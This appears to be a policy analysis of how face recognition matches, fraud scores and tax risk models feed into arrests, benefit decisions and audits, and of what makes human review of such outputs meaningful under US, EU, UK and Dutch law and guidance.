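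Kilmer had claimed *qualified immunity*, which protects US officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. The judge denied it at this stage. The denial is probably the more important part of the ruling for police officers, because it means the lack of an AI-specific statute or precedent may not protect them. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution has always required probable cause, and the ruling applies that requirement to a tip from AI.

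This is an early decision by one trial judge, and other courts don't have to follow it. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and later evidence may show that he had more than the match.

The legal question was also comparatively easy because, on the facts alleged, there was no other evidence. Police usually have some, and the harder cases are about whether it counts.

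### A match and a witness

In 2023, Detroit police were looking for a woman involved in a robbery and carjacking. A face recognition search on petrol station video produced an old police photograph of Porcha Woodruff. A detective put the photograph in a lineup with five others, and the victim picked it out. Police arrested Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

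This arrest formally complied with a sole-basis rule, because the police had an eyewitness as well as a match. American courts have long accepted a confident identification by a victim as probable cause. Woodruff sued the detective. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, supported her with a brief, ACLU (2024), arguing that a witness identification based solely on a face recognition result is "inherently suggestive". In August 2025 a federal judge in Michigan ruled for the detective, but the ruling contains a warning that such searches "may be fundamentally unreliable" because of flaws in the technology and errors by the people who operate it.

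The ACLU's objection is correct even if the detective does nothing to influence the witness. A face recognition system searches for the faces that most resemble the one in the video, so if it finds the wrong person, that person is likely to look a lot like the culprit. The witness then judges whether the photograph looks like the culprit, which is more or less the comparison the software has already made.

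Detroit has since accepted this argument for its police. In 2024, after Woodruff's arrest, the city settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its officers had wrongly arrested in 2020 because of a false face recognition match. Under the settlement, officers may not arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a photo lineup that directly follows one. They need independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime. This rule is better than most of the statutes.

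### How much a lookalike lineup is worth

The figures here illustrate the difference between independent and dependent evidence. They do not come from any study of lineups.

Suppose that after the match, the odds that the suspect is the culprit are even, or 1 to 1. New evidence multiplies these odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the suspect is guilty than if the suspect is innocent.

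The first case is an ordinary lineup, where the suspect is there for some reason other than appearance, such as owning the getaway car. If a witness picks a guilty suspect 80% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 80/10, or 8. The odds rise to 8 to 1, which is a probability of 8/9, or 89%.

Now suppose the suspect is in the lineup because software found the face. The witness still picks a guilty suspect 80% of the time. But an innocent suspect is a lookalike, so say the witness picks him or her 64% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to 80/64, or 1.25, and the odds of guilt rise from even to only 1.25 to 1. The file now contains a positive identification by the victim, but the probability of guilt has risen only from 50% to 56%.

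Even odds may also be a generous starting point. If only one match in six is right, as with the EU passenger data (a very different system), the numbers get much worse:

| Chance that the match is right | After independent evidence (ratio 8) | After a lookalike lineup (ratio 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 89% | 56% |
| 1 in 6 | 62% | 20% |

Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, searches more than 70 billion images collected from the internet, or around eight or nine for every person on earth. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) argues that a collection this large makes false matches very likely. The size should also make false matches more convincing. The closest innocent lookalike among billions of photographs will usually resemble the suspect more than the closest among a few thousand local arrest photos, so a witness will find it harder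 to tell them apart.

A second look by an official has the same weakness as a lineup. The brief cites research by the psychologist David White and colleagues showing that people make errors about half the time when they decide which faces in a list of candidates match the search image. Two reviewers looking at the same blurred picture and the same lookalike will often make the same mistake. If each had a 50% chance of error, both would therefore be wrong more often than the quarter of the time expected if their errors were unrelated. The AI Act's two-person check should therefore catch careless matches more reliably than good lookalikes.

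Phone location data, a fingerprint, a car at the scene or stolen goods in the suspect's home would all count as independent evidence, since none of them is more likely to implicate an innocent person because of that person's face. Such evidence can also suggest that a suspect is innocent. Robert Dillon, who lives in Fort Myers, Florida, is suing over his arrest for an incident at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, at the other end of the state. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer who applied for the warrant knew that a licence-plate database query had shown no sign of Dillon's cars in the county on the days around the incident, but left this out of the application. Other alleged omissions include the poor quality of the image used for the search and physical differences between Dillon and the suspect.

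If the plate result were four times as likely for an innocent man as for a guilty one (again an invented figure), it would cut the 56% probability of guilt from the lookalike lineup to 24%. Most sole-basis rules require only supporting evidence, so they would not make an officer look for or report evidence of innocence like this.

### The Tolbert warrant

*State v. Tolbert*, a murder case in Cleveland, Ohio, is the most useful of the face recognition cases because the warrant failed twice even though the police had a good deal of other evidence. The appeals court's opinion (Calabrese, 2025) describes the investigation in detail.

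On 14 February 2024, street cameras recorded a man in a dark Adidas sweatshirt and trousers shooting another man in the back. Nobody could name the gunman, but he had run towards 403 East 152nd Street. Detectives watched the live cameras around that building. On 20 February they saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and walk go from there to a shop. They sent still images from the shop's video to the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, an intelligence office that serves several police agencies.

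The centre ran the images through Clearview. The results included eight photographs, two of which showed Qeyeon Tolbert, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025). The centre's email called him a "likely match". Police said they then learned that Tolbert was on parole to Apartment 1 at 403 East 152nd Street.

Detective Michael Legg wrote in his application for a search warrant that police had "received an identification" of the suspect through the Fusion Center. He did not mention face recognition or the other candidates. He also left out the report's disclaimer that investigators were to treat results as leads, verify them independently and not use them in any court filing. A judge signed the warrant. Officers found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit in the apartment, and Tolbert was charged with murder.

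The word "identification" covers two separate questions, whether the man in the shop was Tolbert and whether that man was the killer.

The software was used only for the first question, and its answer had some strong independent support. Clearview searched by face, not by address, so a random lookalike from the internet would have been very unlikely to be on parole to the building that detectives were already watching. The defence disputed the parole address, arguing that a state police database did not list the apartment as his. If the police were right about the address, it corroborated the match much better than a lineup would have.

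The match did not help answer the second question. Detectives had linked the man in the shop to the gunman by comparing their build, hair, clothes and gait, and by the location. This evidence existed before anyone ran the search, so it did not come from the AI output, but it may not have been very strong. The defence also said that video from the night of the shooting showed the suspect entering and leaving number 363, and never number 403.

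The warrant did not rest on the match alone, so a simple rule against using a match as the only ground would probably have allowed it. The courts have instead focused on what the detective told the judge.

In January 2025 the trial judge, Richard McMonagle, suppressed the evidence from the search. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that he compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which cannot by itself establish probable cause. The state appealed, arguing that there was probable cause and that the affidavit contained no false statements or improper omissions.

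The appeals court reversed the ruling in September 2025 because the trial judge had skipped required steps, Calabrese explained, not because it approved of the warrant. Under *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 US Supreme Court case, a court must first decide whether the officer made a false statement deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. Omissions count if the officer meant them to mislead or was reckless about whether they would. The court then removes the false material and decides whether the rest of the affidavit still shows probable cause. Ohio law adds a test for hidden inferences, where an officer presents a conclusion as a fact. The more relevant the inference is to the judge's decision, and the more complicated the reasoning behind it, the more the judge needs a chance to examine it. Tolbert argued that turning a "likely match" into an "identification" was such an inference.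 The trial judge had made no findings on any of this, so the appeals court sent the case back to him.

On 6 January 2026 the trial court quashed the warrant again, this time with findings. According to the ACLU of Ohio, the court held that the affidavit contained statements that were deliberately false or made with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the rest of it did not establish probable cause. The state appealed three days later. In this second appeal, the two sides disagree about whether a warrant application is a "court filing" as the disclaimer uses the term.

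The *Franks* test is in practice stricter than a "not the sole basis" rule, because the evidence left after removing the match has to be enough for probable cause. But it only applies if the officer misled the judge. If the officer openly describes the match as a lead, lists the other candidates and explains the rest of the evidence, the judge considers all of it together. This gives the police a good reason to be candid, provided that defendants find out about the search.

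Warrant affidavits often don't mention face recognition. In Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, the sheriff's office obtained a warrant for Randal Quran Reid, a Georgia man, over a theft. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that the office also obtained warrants for two other people over the same theft and later withdrew all of them. The affidavits cited "a credible source" without mentioning face recognition, and the same judge signed every one.

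### The police case for leads

Police have a good argument that a match should be allowed to start an investigation, even though it cannot justify enforcement on its own. Detectives have always worked from weak leads, such as anonymous calls, rumours and partial number plates, and are not expected to have probable cause before following them up. If police needed corroboration before they could look at a match, the technology would be useless when they need it most, which is when they have a picture and no name.

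The Cleveland investigation fits this description. Detectives had video of the shooting and of a man they suspected, and the search gave them a name that they could check against parole records within a day. In 2018, police in Annapolis, Maryland, used face recognition to identify the man they had arrested for shooting five people at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper. He was refusing to give his name, and the fingerprint check was slow. Police had no doubt that they had the right person, and they needed the match only to learn who he was.

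The alternatives to facial recognition are not very reliable either. Eyewitnesses often pick innocent people out of lineups, with or without software. A match can also help clear someone, which is why Virginia lets defendants use one. Supporters can point to the small number of publicly known wrongful arrests. The ACLU counted 14 in the United States by April 2026, including those of Williams, Woodruff and Reid. ACLU lawyers also cite records the *Washington Post* obtained of more than 1,000 investigations using the technology in 15 states over four years.

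Dividing one number by the other would be wrong, though, because the 14 arrests are only the ones that became public. The *Post* found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software, so someone who pleads guilty to a minor theft, or whose charges are dropped, may never learn that their name came from it.

Official policy in the United States mostly treats face recognition matches as leads. The Ohio Attorney General's office, which supported the state in the first Tolbert appeal, has described Clearview results as "merely an investigative lead". The Fusion Center's policy does not allow police to use its face recognition reports as probable cause. The ACLU's Tolbert brief relies on these policies and doesn't seem to object to the principle. The disagreement is over the follow-up, and whether it could have shown that the match was wrong. Checking a parole address could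 have shown this, but asking a second officer whether the two faces look alike usually couldn't.

### What happens to the rule in practice

There is fairly good evidence that police often ignore the rule. A January 2025 *Washington Post* investigation, *Arrested by AI*, used records from 23 police departments that kept detailed information about their use of face recognition. It found that 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested people identified by the software without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of these arrests violated the departments' own policies. The 23 departments were not a random sample, though departments that keep detailed records are unlikely to be the most careless. The figure also counts departments, so it does not show what share of arrests lacked corroboration.

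The individual cases follow the same pattern. Florence's policy treated matches only as leads, according to Osorio's complaint. In Reno, Nevada, Jason Killinger is suing over his arrest after a false match. According to his amended complaint, quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the arresting officer testified in January 2026 that such an arrest required corroboration "and there was none in Killinger's case". If the complaint is accurate, the officer could state the rule two years after the arrest. A disclaimer at the bottom of a report does not make anyone check that it was followed, and judges can't ask about a facial recognition search if they don't know it took place.

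It is unclear whether DHS's written rule, Directive 026-11, still applies. The department removed it from its website in February 2025, shortly after the change of administration, and the directive's web page has since been marked as archived. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project classes the removal as a change in practice and lists no current status. Taking a document off a website does not repeal it, so the directive may formally still be in force. But an internal rule of this kind depends on supervisors enforcing it, because people outside the agency usually can't sue over a breach, and it has little value if officers can't tell whether it applies.

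The uncertainty matters because DHS agencies began using face recognition on the street in the same year. Immigration officers have a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app compares the picture with government records. It can return a name, a date of birth and information about immigration status. The officer may have to decide within minutes whether to detain the person.

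DHS has described the app as a lawful tool for verifying identity and immigration status, with a deliberately high matching threshold and access to only a limited set of immigration records. A high threshold should result in fewer false matches but more missed true ones. It does not provide corroborating evidence, which the 2023 directive required however good the match was.

Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officials had told the committee that an apparent match was a "definitive" determination of someone's status. By his account, an officer could ignore a birth certificate showing American citizenship if the app indicated that the person was a foreigner. Thompson opposes the administration, and this is his summary of what officials said. If the summary is accurate, the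 practice is the reverse of a sole-basis rule, because the AI output is sufficient and officers can disregard independent evidence against it.

In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported court testimony that, during an immigration operation in Oregon, the app had returned two different names for the same woman, so at least one must have been wrong.

The practices triggered by the "principal basis" test in the OMB memorandum do not require an officer to have a second piece of evidence. In an ordinary investigation, a detective who gets a match has days or weeks to look for other evidence. During a street stop, the best independent evidence is often a document the person is carrying, such as a passport card or a birth certificate. A sole-basis rule for street stops would have to require officers to look at those documents and, if they believe the app instead, to explain why in writing.

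## What makes a human decision meaningful

In the hypothetical benefits case, an official spent four minutes on a claim with a fraud score of 87 and confirmed the suspicion. Six things determine whether that was meaningful human involvement. The official needs the authority to change the outcome, the competence to judge the score, access to the evidence, and enough time. The official must also actually consider the claim, and do so before the agency stops the payments.

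These requirements come from several overlapping texts. Most of them are regulators' guidance, which a court is free to disagree with.

### Where the requirements come from

The EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines on automated decisions in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR "by fabricating human involvement". The person who reviews a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data.

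The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) expanded these few lines into a long set of questions in its March 2025 consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention*. The final version followed on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The draft's questions cover practical matters, such as how many cases a reviewer handles in a day and whether reviewers face consequences for going against the algorithm. The authority says the document is not a checklist, because not every question will suit every process.

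The British draft guidance of 31 March 2026 is shorter and firmer. The ICO expects a reviewer to assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, to have the discretion and authority to change the decision, to understand the system, and to take the relevant data into account. The draft is apparently not yet final. Wiggin reports that the consultation closed on 29 May, but *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November by the ICO's successor, the Information Commission, still describes the Commission's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

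Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. These requirements cover only what overseers are able to do, so an agency could buy a system that meets all of them and still have staff who never disagree with it.

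Organisations vary in how thoroughly they check AI outputs. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment of the British draft, cites a government survey of organisations that have adopted AI. Of these, 84% say they check its outputs and 67% report significant checking, so roughly one in six seem to do only limited checking. Only 2% report no oversight. The answers are self-reported, and the survey covers all uses of AI, including many that involve no decisions about people.

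The draft sets no thresholds for meaningful human involvement. According to the same assessment, the ICO considered specifying which degrees of involvement count as meaningful, as part of a larger package that included a review of technical solutions, but judged the package too demanding to deliver. Agencies therefore have criteria but must work out for themselves how much of each is enough.

### Authority to change the outcome

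Authority is the easiest element to write into a job description, but a job description is weak evidence that someone can change a decision in practice. The Dutch authority gives the example of a manager who receives an automatic alert about an underperforming employee. The manager sees at once that the system has linked the alert to the wrong person but, despite being formally in charge, can't correct it because nobody has explained how.

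Officials can also have the authority to overrule an algorithm but rarely use it because they would have to justify doing so. Poland's employment advisers seldom changed the categories the algorithm assigned. Their handbook stated that the system recorded every change. According to research that Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites, a trainer also warned staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Advisers who left the category alone did not face the same warning. An agency that wants its officials to have real authority should require reasons both for agreeing and for disagreeing with the algorithm, or for neither.

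Officials can also lose authority in a subtler way, when the software narrows their choices. Before the fraud model was introduced, the benefits official might have been able to reduce a payment, ask for a missing document or agree a repayment plan. If the screen offers only "confirm" and "reject", the official can still overrule the model but can no longer decide how to handle the case.

Evidence that reviewers lack the authority to override an AI output is mostly found in the workplace. It includes the absence of a written override procedure, a rule that reviewers must refer disagreements to a manager, and a history of reprimands. A very low override rate is not conclusive, but the Dutch data protection authority treats override figures as a starting point for investigation.

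### Competence

A reviewer needs to know about both the decision and the software. The Dutch draft has a good question for testing knowledge of the decision, which is whether the reviewer could have made it without the algorithm. The ICO wants reviewers trained on the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The Dutch draft suggests asking reviewers how the output changes when an input changes, which groups the system flags more often, and how often it is wrong.

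Understanding what a fraud score means matters a great deal. If the model's precision is only 20%, an official who reads a score of 87 as an 87% chance of fraud will approach the file with far too much suspicion, however well he or she knows benefits law. Most people would read the score that way unless told otherwise.

Competence is harder to achieve with some systems than others. The Dutch authority thinks an organisation can usually arrange meaningful review fairly easily when software applies fixed rules. The extent of profiling matters under the British rule because, according to the ICO, profiling is often so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge the result.

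When no single person has both kinds of knowledge, the Dutch draft suggests a team in which the officials who decide cases work with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm. This is sensible for a large agency, but it helps only if the officials can reach those colleagues while the case is still open.

According to the Dutch authority's summary, an Austrian administrative court ruled in a case about an algorithm that the organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they do not adopt the results uncritically. Training records are evidence of this, but asking a few reviewers what the score measures is a better check.

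### Access to the underlying evidence

British and Dutch guidance differ on how much a reviewer must be able to see, which matters for benefits. The ICO's draft asks the reviewer to consider the data and factors "on which the decision was based". In its example of meaningful involvement, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning.

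The Dutch draft uses nearly the same example to make a different point. An algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. A manager who read only the clocking-in records would have correctly confirmed that the worker was late but never learned why.

According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, data that the algorithm did not use can also be relevant, such as information from the person concerned. If reviewers have no room to judge whether other factors matter, the decision may still count as solely automated. The draft gives two examples of errors a person can catch. In one, a misplaced comma turns an ordinary amount into an enormous one, which looks like fraud. In the other, an address field is empty because the person's address is protected, perhaps for their safety, and the algorithm draws the wrong conclusion.

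The Dutch reading is the better one for enforcement and benefits because the data that produced a false positive will often still support it, no matter how many times an official rereads them.

Asking people for more information can burden them. A letter demanding six months of bank statements is unpleasant to receive, and the Dutch authority accepts that further investigation can itself significantly affect someone. Data protection law also limits what an agency may collect, especially about health. Reviewers need the option of asking for more and some guidance on when to use it, but they should not be required to ask every time.

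A reviewer's lack of access to information is fairly easy to prove. System logs usually record whether a reviewer opened the claimant's documents, and an auditor can sit beside a reviewer and see what appears on the screen.

### Time

None of these texts sets a minimum review time. The ICO's criteria do not mention time, although a reviewer can hardly take the relevant data into account without it. The Dutch authority says that the ideal amount of time depends on the decision, but that less time makes the involvement less meaningful. It asks about daily averages and minimum quotas, which are much easier to check than what a reviewer was thinking.

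An official who must clear 100 claims in a seven-hour day has just over four minutes for each, about as long as the official in the hypothetical case spent. That may be enough to check whether one payslip matches the declared income, but it is not enough to read six months of bank statements and a letter from the claimant. To judge whether an official spent enough time, an auditor has to compare the time with the size of the file.

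In extreme cases, the reviewer is there mostly for show. The Dutch draft quotes a study of social media moderators who got a few seconds to judge each item an algorithm had flagged. The researcher, Ben Wagner, concluded that people seemed to be involved partly to suggest human agency "when there is actually very little".

### Actual consideration of the case

A reviewer can have authority, training, a complete file and enough time, and still press "confirm" without reading anything. The ICO's draft addresses this by applying its criteria to each decision about a person. It also says that organisations should record how the human took part.

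A useful record contains something that the AI output did not. For example, a note that the claimant's March payslip shows £400 more than she declared is good evidence that someone looked at the payslip. The sentence "I have reviewed the case and agree with the assessment" is weak evidence of review if it appears in 300 files, because it probably came from a template.

Missing records of human review have caused difficulty for the Dutch tax administration. In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), a letter to the responsible minister, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens said that the administration had more than 100 tools for selecting cases. According to the administration's own answers, human intervention did not always take place, or nobody knew whether it did. The authority added that the law does not always require human intervention, particularly where the eventual decision has no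 significant effect. But according to an internal memo, Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025), the authority could not establish from the available information whether the administration complied with Article 22. Some of the tools may have had good human review that nobody recorded.

In another Dutch example, a company that assesses insurance claims tells its reviewers not to find for policyholders too often. A reviewer who follows that instruction may read every page and still decide partly by quota. Benefit agencies with savings targets run the same risk.

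The US state of Oregon tries to ensure that reviewers pay real attention by making them personally responsible. Under the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a form for state agencies dated 16 June, review is complete when a responsible individual confirms that the output is correct and appropriate to use, and is willing to stand behind it. Before release, the reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me — and I'm okay with that." The form does not usually require a new log, because an existing sign-off, such as a signed document or a closed ticket, can serve as the record.

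This question is useful to ask a reviewer who is about to send a letter, because it makes them imagine the mistake, which ticking a box marked "reviewed" does not. It has two weaknesses as a test of meaningful involvement. First, people readily stand behind things they are in no position to judge, so their answer shows how confident they are rather than how competent. Second, blame can push reviewers to accept the system's output. The Dutch authority wants reviewers to be free from punishment for mistakes, though not from all consequences, because fear makes them reluctant to override the system. It also says that responsibility should not rest on the reviewer alone, since the agency chose the system and set the workload.

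Oregon's form asks for more detailed review requirements for higher-risk uses. The low-risk version allows the reviewer to scan the output and verify the facts that would cause harm if wrong. Most facts in a benefits decision would fall into that category.

### Timing

The ICO says explicitly that a human must be involved before the agency applies the decision to anyone, while the reviewer can still change it. Designing the system therefore does not count as human involvement, because the designers finished their work long before any particular case arose. Entering the data does not count either if the system then makes the decision.

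The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automated decisions about drivers that no human had reviewed in advance. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The fine followed complaints from 171 French drivers. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human", the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, as quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has appealed, and there is no final judgment yet, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

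Uber is a private company, but the same article of the GDPR binds public agencies. The French regulator, CNIL, cooperated in the investigation, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention", so the authority did not have to decide whether a cursory human review was meaningful.

The treatment of temporary blocks is the useful part for benefit agencies. A driver who gets the account back after a week has still lost a week's income. Similarly, if an agency automatically suspends payments whenever the score passes 80 and then sends the file to an official, the claimant can miss the rent before the official reviews it, however careful that review is. The ICO also says that an automatic freeze on a bank account over possible fraud can be a significant decision.

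Reviewing a decision after it has taken effect does not count as human involvement in that decision. Agencies will object, correctly, that fraudsters spend the money while the file waits. This is a reason to review high-scoring claims quickly, and it may also be a reason for a legislature to authorise short automatic suspensions with safeguards, which the GDPR allows.

The Dutch authority applies the same principle to tax selection. In its letter to the minister, it says that selecting someone as a risk may have significant consequences only after meaningful human intervention, and must not automatically have other significant effects.

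A process can also follow this rule and still involve people too late. The Dutch draft contrasts an algorithm that labels a pupil a "slacker" with one that supplies several pieces of information from which a teacher draws a conclusion. In both cases a person acts before anything happens to the pupil, but with the label, the decision has more or less been made by the time the person checks it. The authority accepts that a thorough analysis at that stage can still be meaningful, though reviewers have to do more work.

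### The American duty to give reasons

US federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22, but the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) may have a similar effect. Courts can set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency fails that test if, for example, it ignores an important aspect of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis of Governing for Impact, a legal policy group, argue that these old duties require substantive human involvement when an agency writes regulations. An agency that relies on a mathematical model must explain its assumptions and defend its method, so they argue that an agency relying on a language model must explain how it chose, prompted and checked that model. They also point out that the APA lets agencies act only "after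 consideration of the relevant matter presented". In their view, Congress expected the agency to reason through the problem, and an agency that signs whatever the software produces has not done so.

A federal appeals court has warned that officials who rely on "severely skewed staff summaries" of public comments on proposed rules may breach their duty to consider what people wrote. The same reasoning probably applies to skewed summaries written by a language model.

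Ascher and Lewis criticize a plan that the *Washington Post* obtained in summer 2025. In it, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, proposed using AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. According to Ascher and Lewis, the plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-written proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment.

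Someone who reads 250 words a minute can read 3,000 words, about six pages, in 12 minutes, with no time left to look anything up. Spending 0.01 seconds on each of 50,000 comments would take a little over eight minutes. Nobody can read a comment that fast, so the planners must have assumed that people would not read most of them. The plan would fail the time element for almost any regulation that matters.

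Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and concede that pure rubber-stamping may be unrealistic. DOGE's former general counsel has written that agencies still need human lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence* that an agency may rely on an AI tool if it can show that the tool performs as intended. In his view, refusing to use a tool that demonstrably does better than people would almost certainly be arbitrary. But an agency can validate a tool this way only for tasks that repeat. The Environmental Protection Agency sets basically one national air quality standard per pollutant, so a chatbot has no track record at setting them, and officials must do the full analysis themselves.

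On Coglianese's argument, a fraud score is a better candidate for reliance than an air quality standard, because an agency can check thousands of scores against what investigators later found. The American and European approaches differ most in how much weight they give this kind of testing. A well-tested model may give an agency the good reasons the APA requires, but its accuracy doesn't show that a person took part in the decision, which is the test under Article 22. An agency with an excellent model and idle reviewers might well satisfy the APA but not Article 22.

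### Three borderline cases

The hypothetical benefits agency could organise its review in three ways that take less staff time. In the first, an official receives a list of 200 high-scoring claims with a one-line summary of each. The official can remove any of them, and approves the rest together after 20 minutes. In the second, officials thoroughly examine a random 10% of the claims before payments stop, and the software stops payments on the others. In the third, an official handles claims one at a time but sees only the score.

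| Element | Batch approval | The 90% outside the sample | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Yes, the official can remove a claim | Nobody exercises any | Yes, formally |
| Competence | Possibly | Nobody applies any | Possibly, but the official cannot use it |
| Access to evidence | One line per claim | None | None |
| Time | Six seconds per claim | None | Any amount, without benefit |
| Actual consideration | Of the list, perhaps | None | Of the score only |
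| Before it takes effect | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meaningful? | No | No | No |

Batch approval mainly fails the requirement for consideration, because the ICO's criteria apply to each decision about a person. However, 200 approvals with the same timestamp would be harmless if officials had already examined every claim and the final click only sent the results. The agency would need records of that earlier work to prove it. Without them, the shared timestamp would strongly suggest that officials had not considered each claim.

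Sampling protects only the claimants whose cases are sampled. The ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks because some decisions never receive one. Oregon accepts sampling for repetitive, low-risk processes, such as using AI to convert scanned pages into text. That is reasonable because the output is a transcription and someone may still decide the case later, whereas stopping a payment is itself a decision. An American agency could also use its sample to help show that the model works, so the same 10% sample might be more useful in a US court than in a European one.

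An official who sees only the score can overrule it but has no basis for doing so. More time or better training would not help. According to a document of the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, the SCHUFA ruling on heavy reliance on a score applies even if a person makes the final decision, so it covers this official.

If reviewers see a risk rating without the case file, the agency can easily give them the file, since it already holds it. DWP's reviewers of Universal Credit advances see the claim information but not the risk rating. They cannot judge the algorithm, but they don't need to, because they must find their own reason to refuse an advance.

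## How a tax risk score becomes an audit

Tax agencies tend to put their most thorough human check last. A tax examiner may look closely at a flagged return only after the agency has selected it for audit, whereas a DWP employee looks at a flagged request before the department refuses any money. Whether the later check is good enough depends on how the agency selected the return and how much an audit burdens someone whose return was correct.

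### From the score to the examiner

The IRS has scored tax returns with its DIF formula since 1969. More recently, it replaced the employees who classified high-scoring individual returns with a machine-learning model, according to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the agency's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). The IRS manual still describes classification by hand. About 29% of the field audits that the agency's small business and self-employed division closed in fiscal 2023 began with a DIF score, though the share varies widely from year to year.

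The model learns how the lines of a tax return relate to one another across nearly all individual returns for the year, then calculates an expected amount for each line the taxpayer filled in. The further the reported amount is from the expected one, the higher the line's risk score. Suppose someone with a salary of $70,000 deducts $20,000 for charitable gifts, and the expected amount is $3,000 (invented figures). That line will score high, although the taxpayer may really have given that much. The examiner receives the model's top three issues with the return, and the examiner and their manager can drop any of them or add others.

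The IRS had decent reasons for the change. Managers told TIGTA that human classifiers had reached different results on the same returns. The agency also tested the model against manual classification in a controlled pilot. It then moved 14 classifiers to audit work, which it estimates could produce about $26.1 million in additional assessments a year.

Classification used to settle whether to audit a return and, if so, which issues to examine. As TIGTA describes it, the model's output addresses only which issues to examine. An examiner can still drop a return before writing to the taxpayer, so the examiner is the first real check on whether to audit it.

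Human classifiers still review returns from larger businesses. For corporations with assets between $10 million and $250 million, the IRS uses another anomaly model to find returns that new examiners can train on. The classifiers who review these returns do not see the scores, so like DWP's reviewers, they must find their own reason to call a case high-risk. For the 2021 tax year, the IRS identified 1,617 potential large partnerships and sent 150 of their returns to classifiers. It selected 82 returns for audit, three of them from outside the 150. The IRS therefore did not select nearly half of the returns that classifiers reviewed, although a shortage of examiners may explain some of that.

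The 82 partnerships had average assets of more than $10 billion. Their returns are far more complicated than a wage earner's, which justifies the extra attention. But a wage earner who is wrongly flagged is much less able to afford an accountant.

### What the taxpayer can contest

The taxpayer's rights begin late in this sequence.

| Step | Who decides | What the taxpayer can contest |
|---|---|---|
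| Scoring | Software, using a method the IRS chose | Nothing, and the method is secret |
| Ranking | Managers, through the number of audits they plan | Nothing |
| Classification | A model for high-scoring individual returns, a person for many business returns | Nothing |
| Opening the audit | Usually an examiner or manager | Very little |
| Examination | The examiner, under a manager | The facts and the law, with documents, a meeting with the manager, mediation or an appeal |
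| Assessment | The IRS, or the Tax Court if the taxpayer petitions in time | The amount of tax and any penalty |

US courts rarely look at why the IRS chose someone for an audit. In *Greenberg's Express* (1974), the Tax Court held that it would generally not examine the agency's motives or procedures, because it decides the tax afresh on the evidence before it. The court allows an exception for unconstitutional selection, such as selection by race, but a taxpayer would need evidence that usually only the IRS has.

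The IRS deliberately keeps its methods secret. TXCPA's *IRS Use of Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics to Modernize Operations* (2026), an article for Texas accountants, accepts that the agency should not give taxpayers tempted to cheat "a map to the audit minefield", but argues that it should disclose more than it does. The IRS could reveal which kinds of models it uses and how often their flags are wrong without showing taxpayers how to avoid being flagged.

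Section 6751(b) of the US tax code separately requires a supervisor to approve most penalties in writing before the IRS assesses them. Congress exempted penalties that the agency calculates automatically by electronic means, which are the ones with the least human involvement.

### What IRS manual 10.24.1 requires

The IRS issued its AI policy, section 10.24.1 of its manual, on 10 February 2026. The policy presumes that AI is high-impact if it "informs or influences" whether the agency audits a taxpayer or which parts of a return it audits. The model that recommends three issues meets the second criterion, even though the examiner is free to ignore them.

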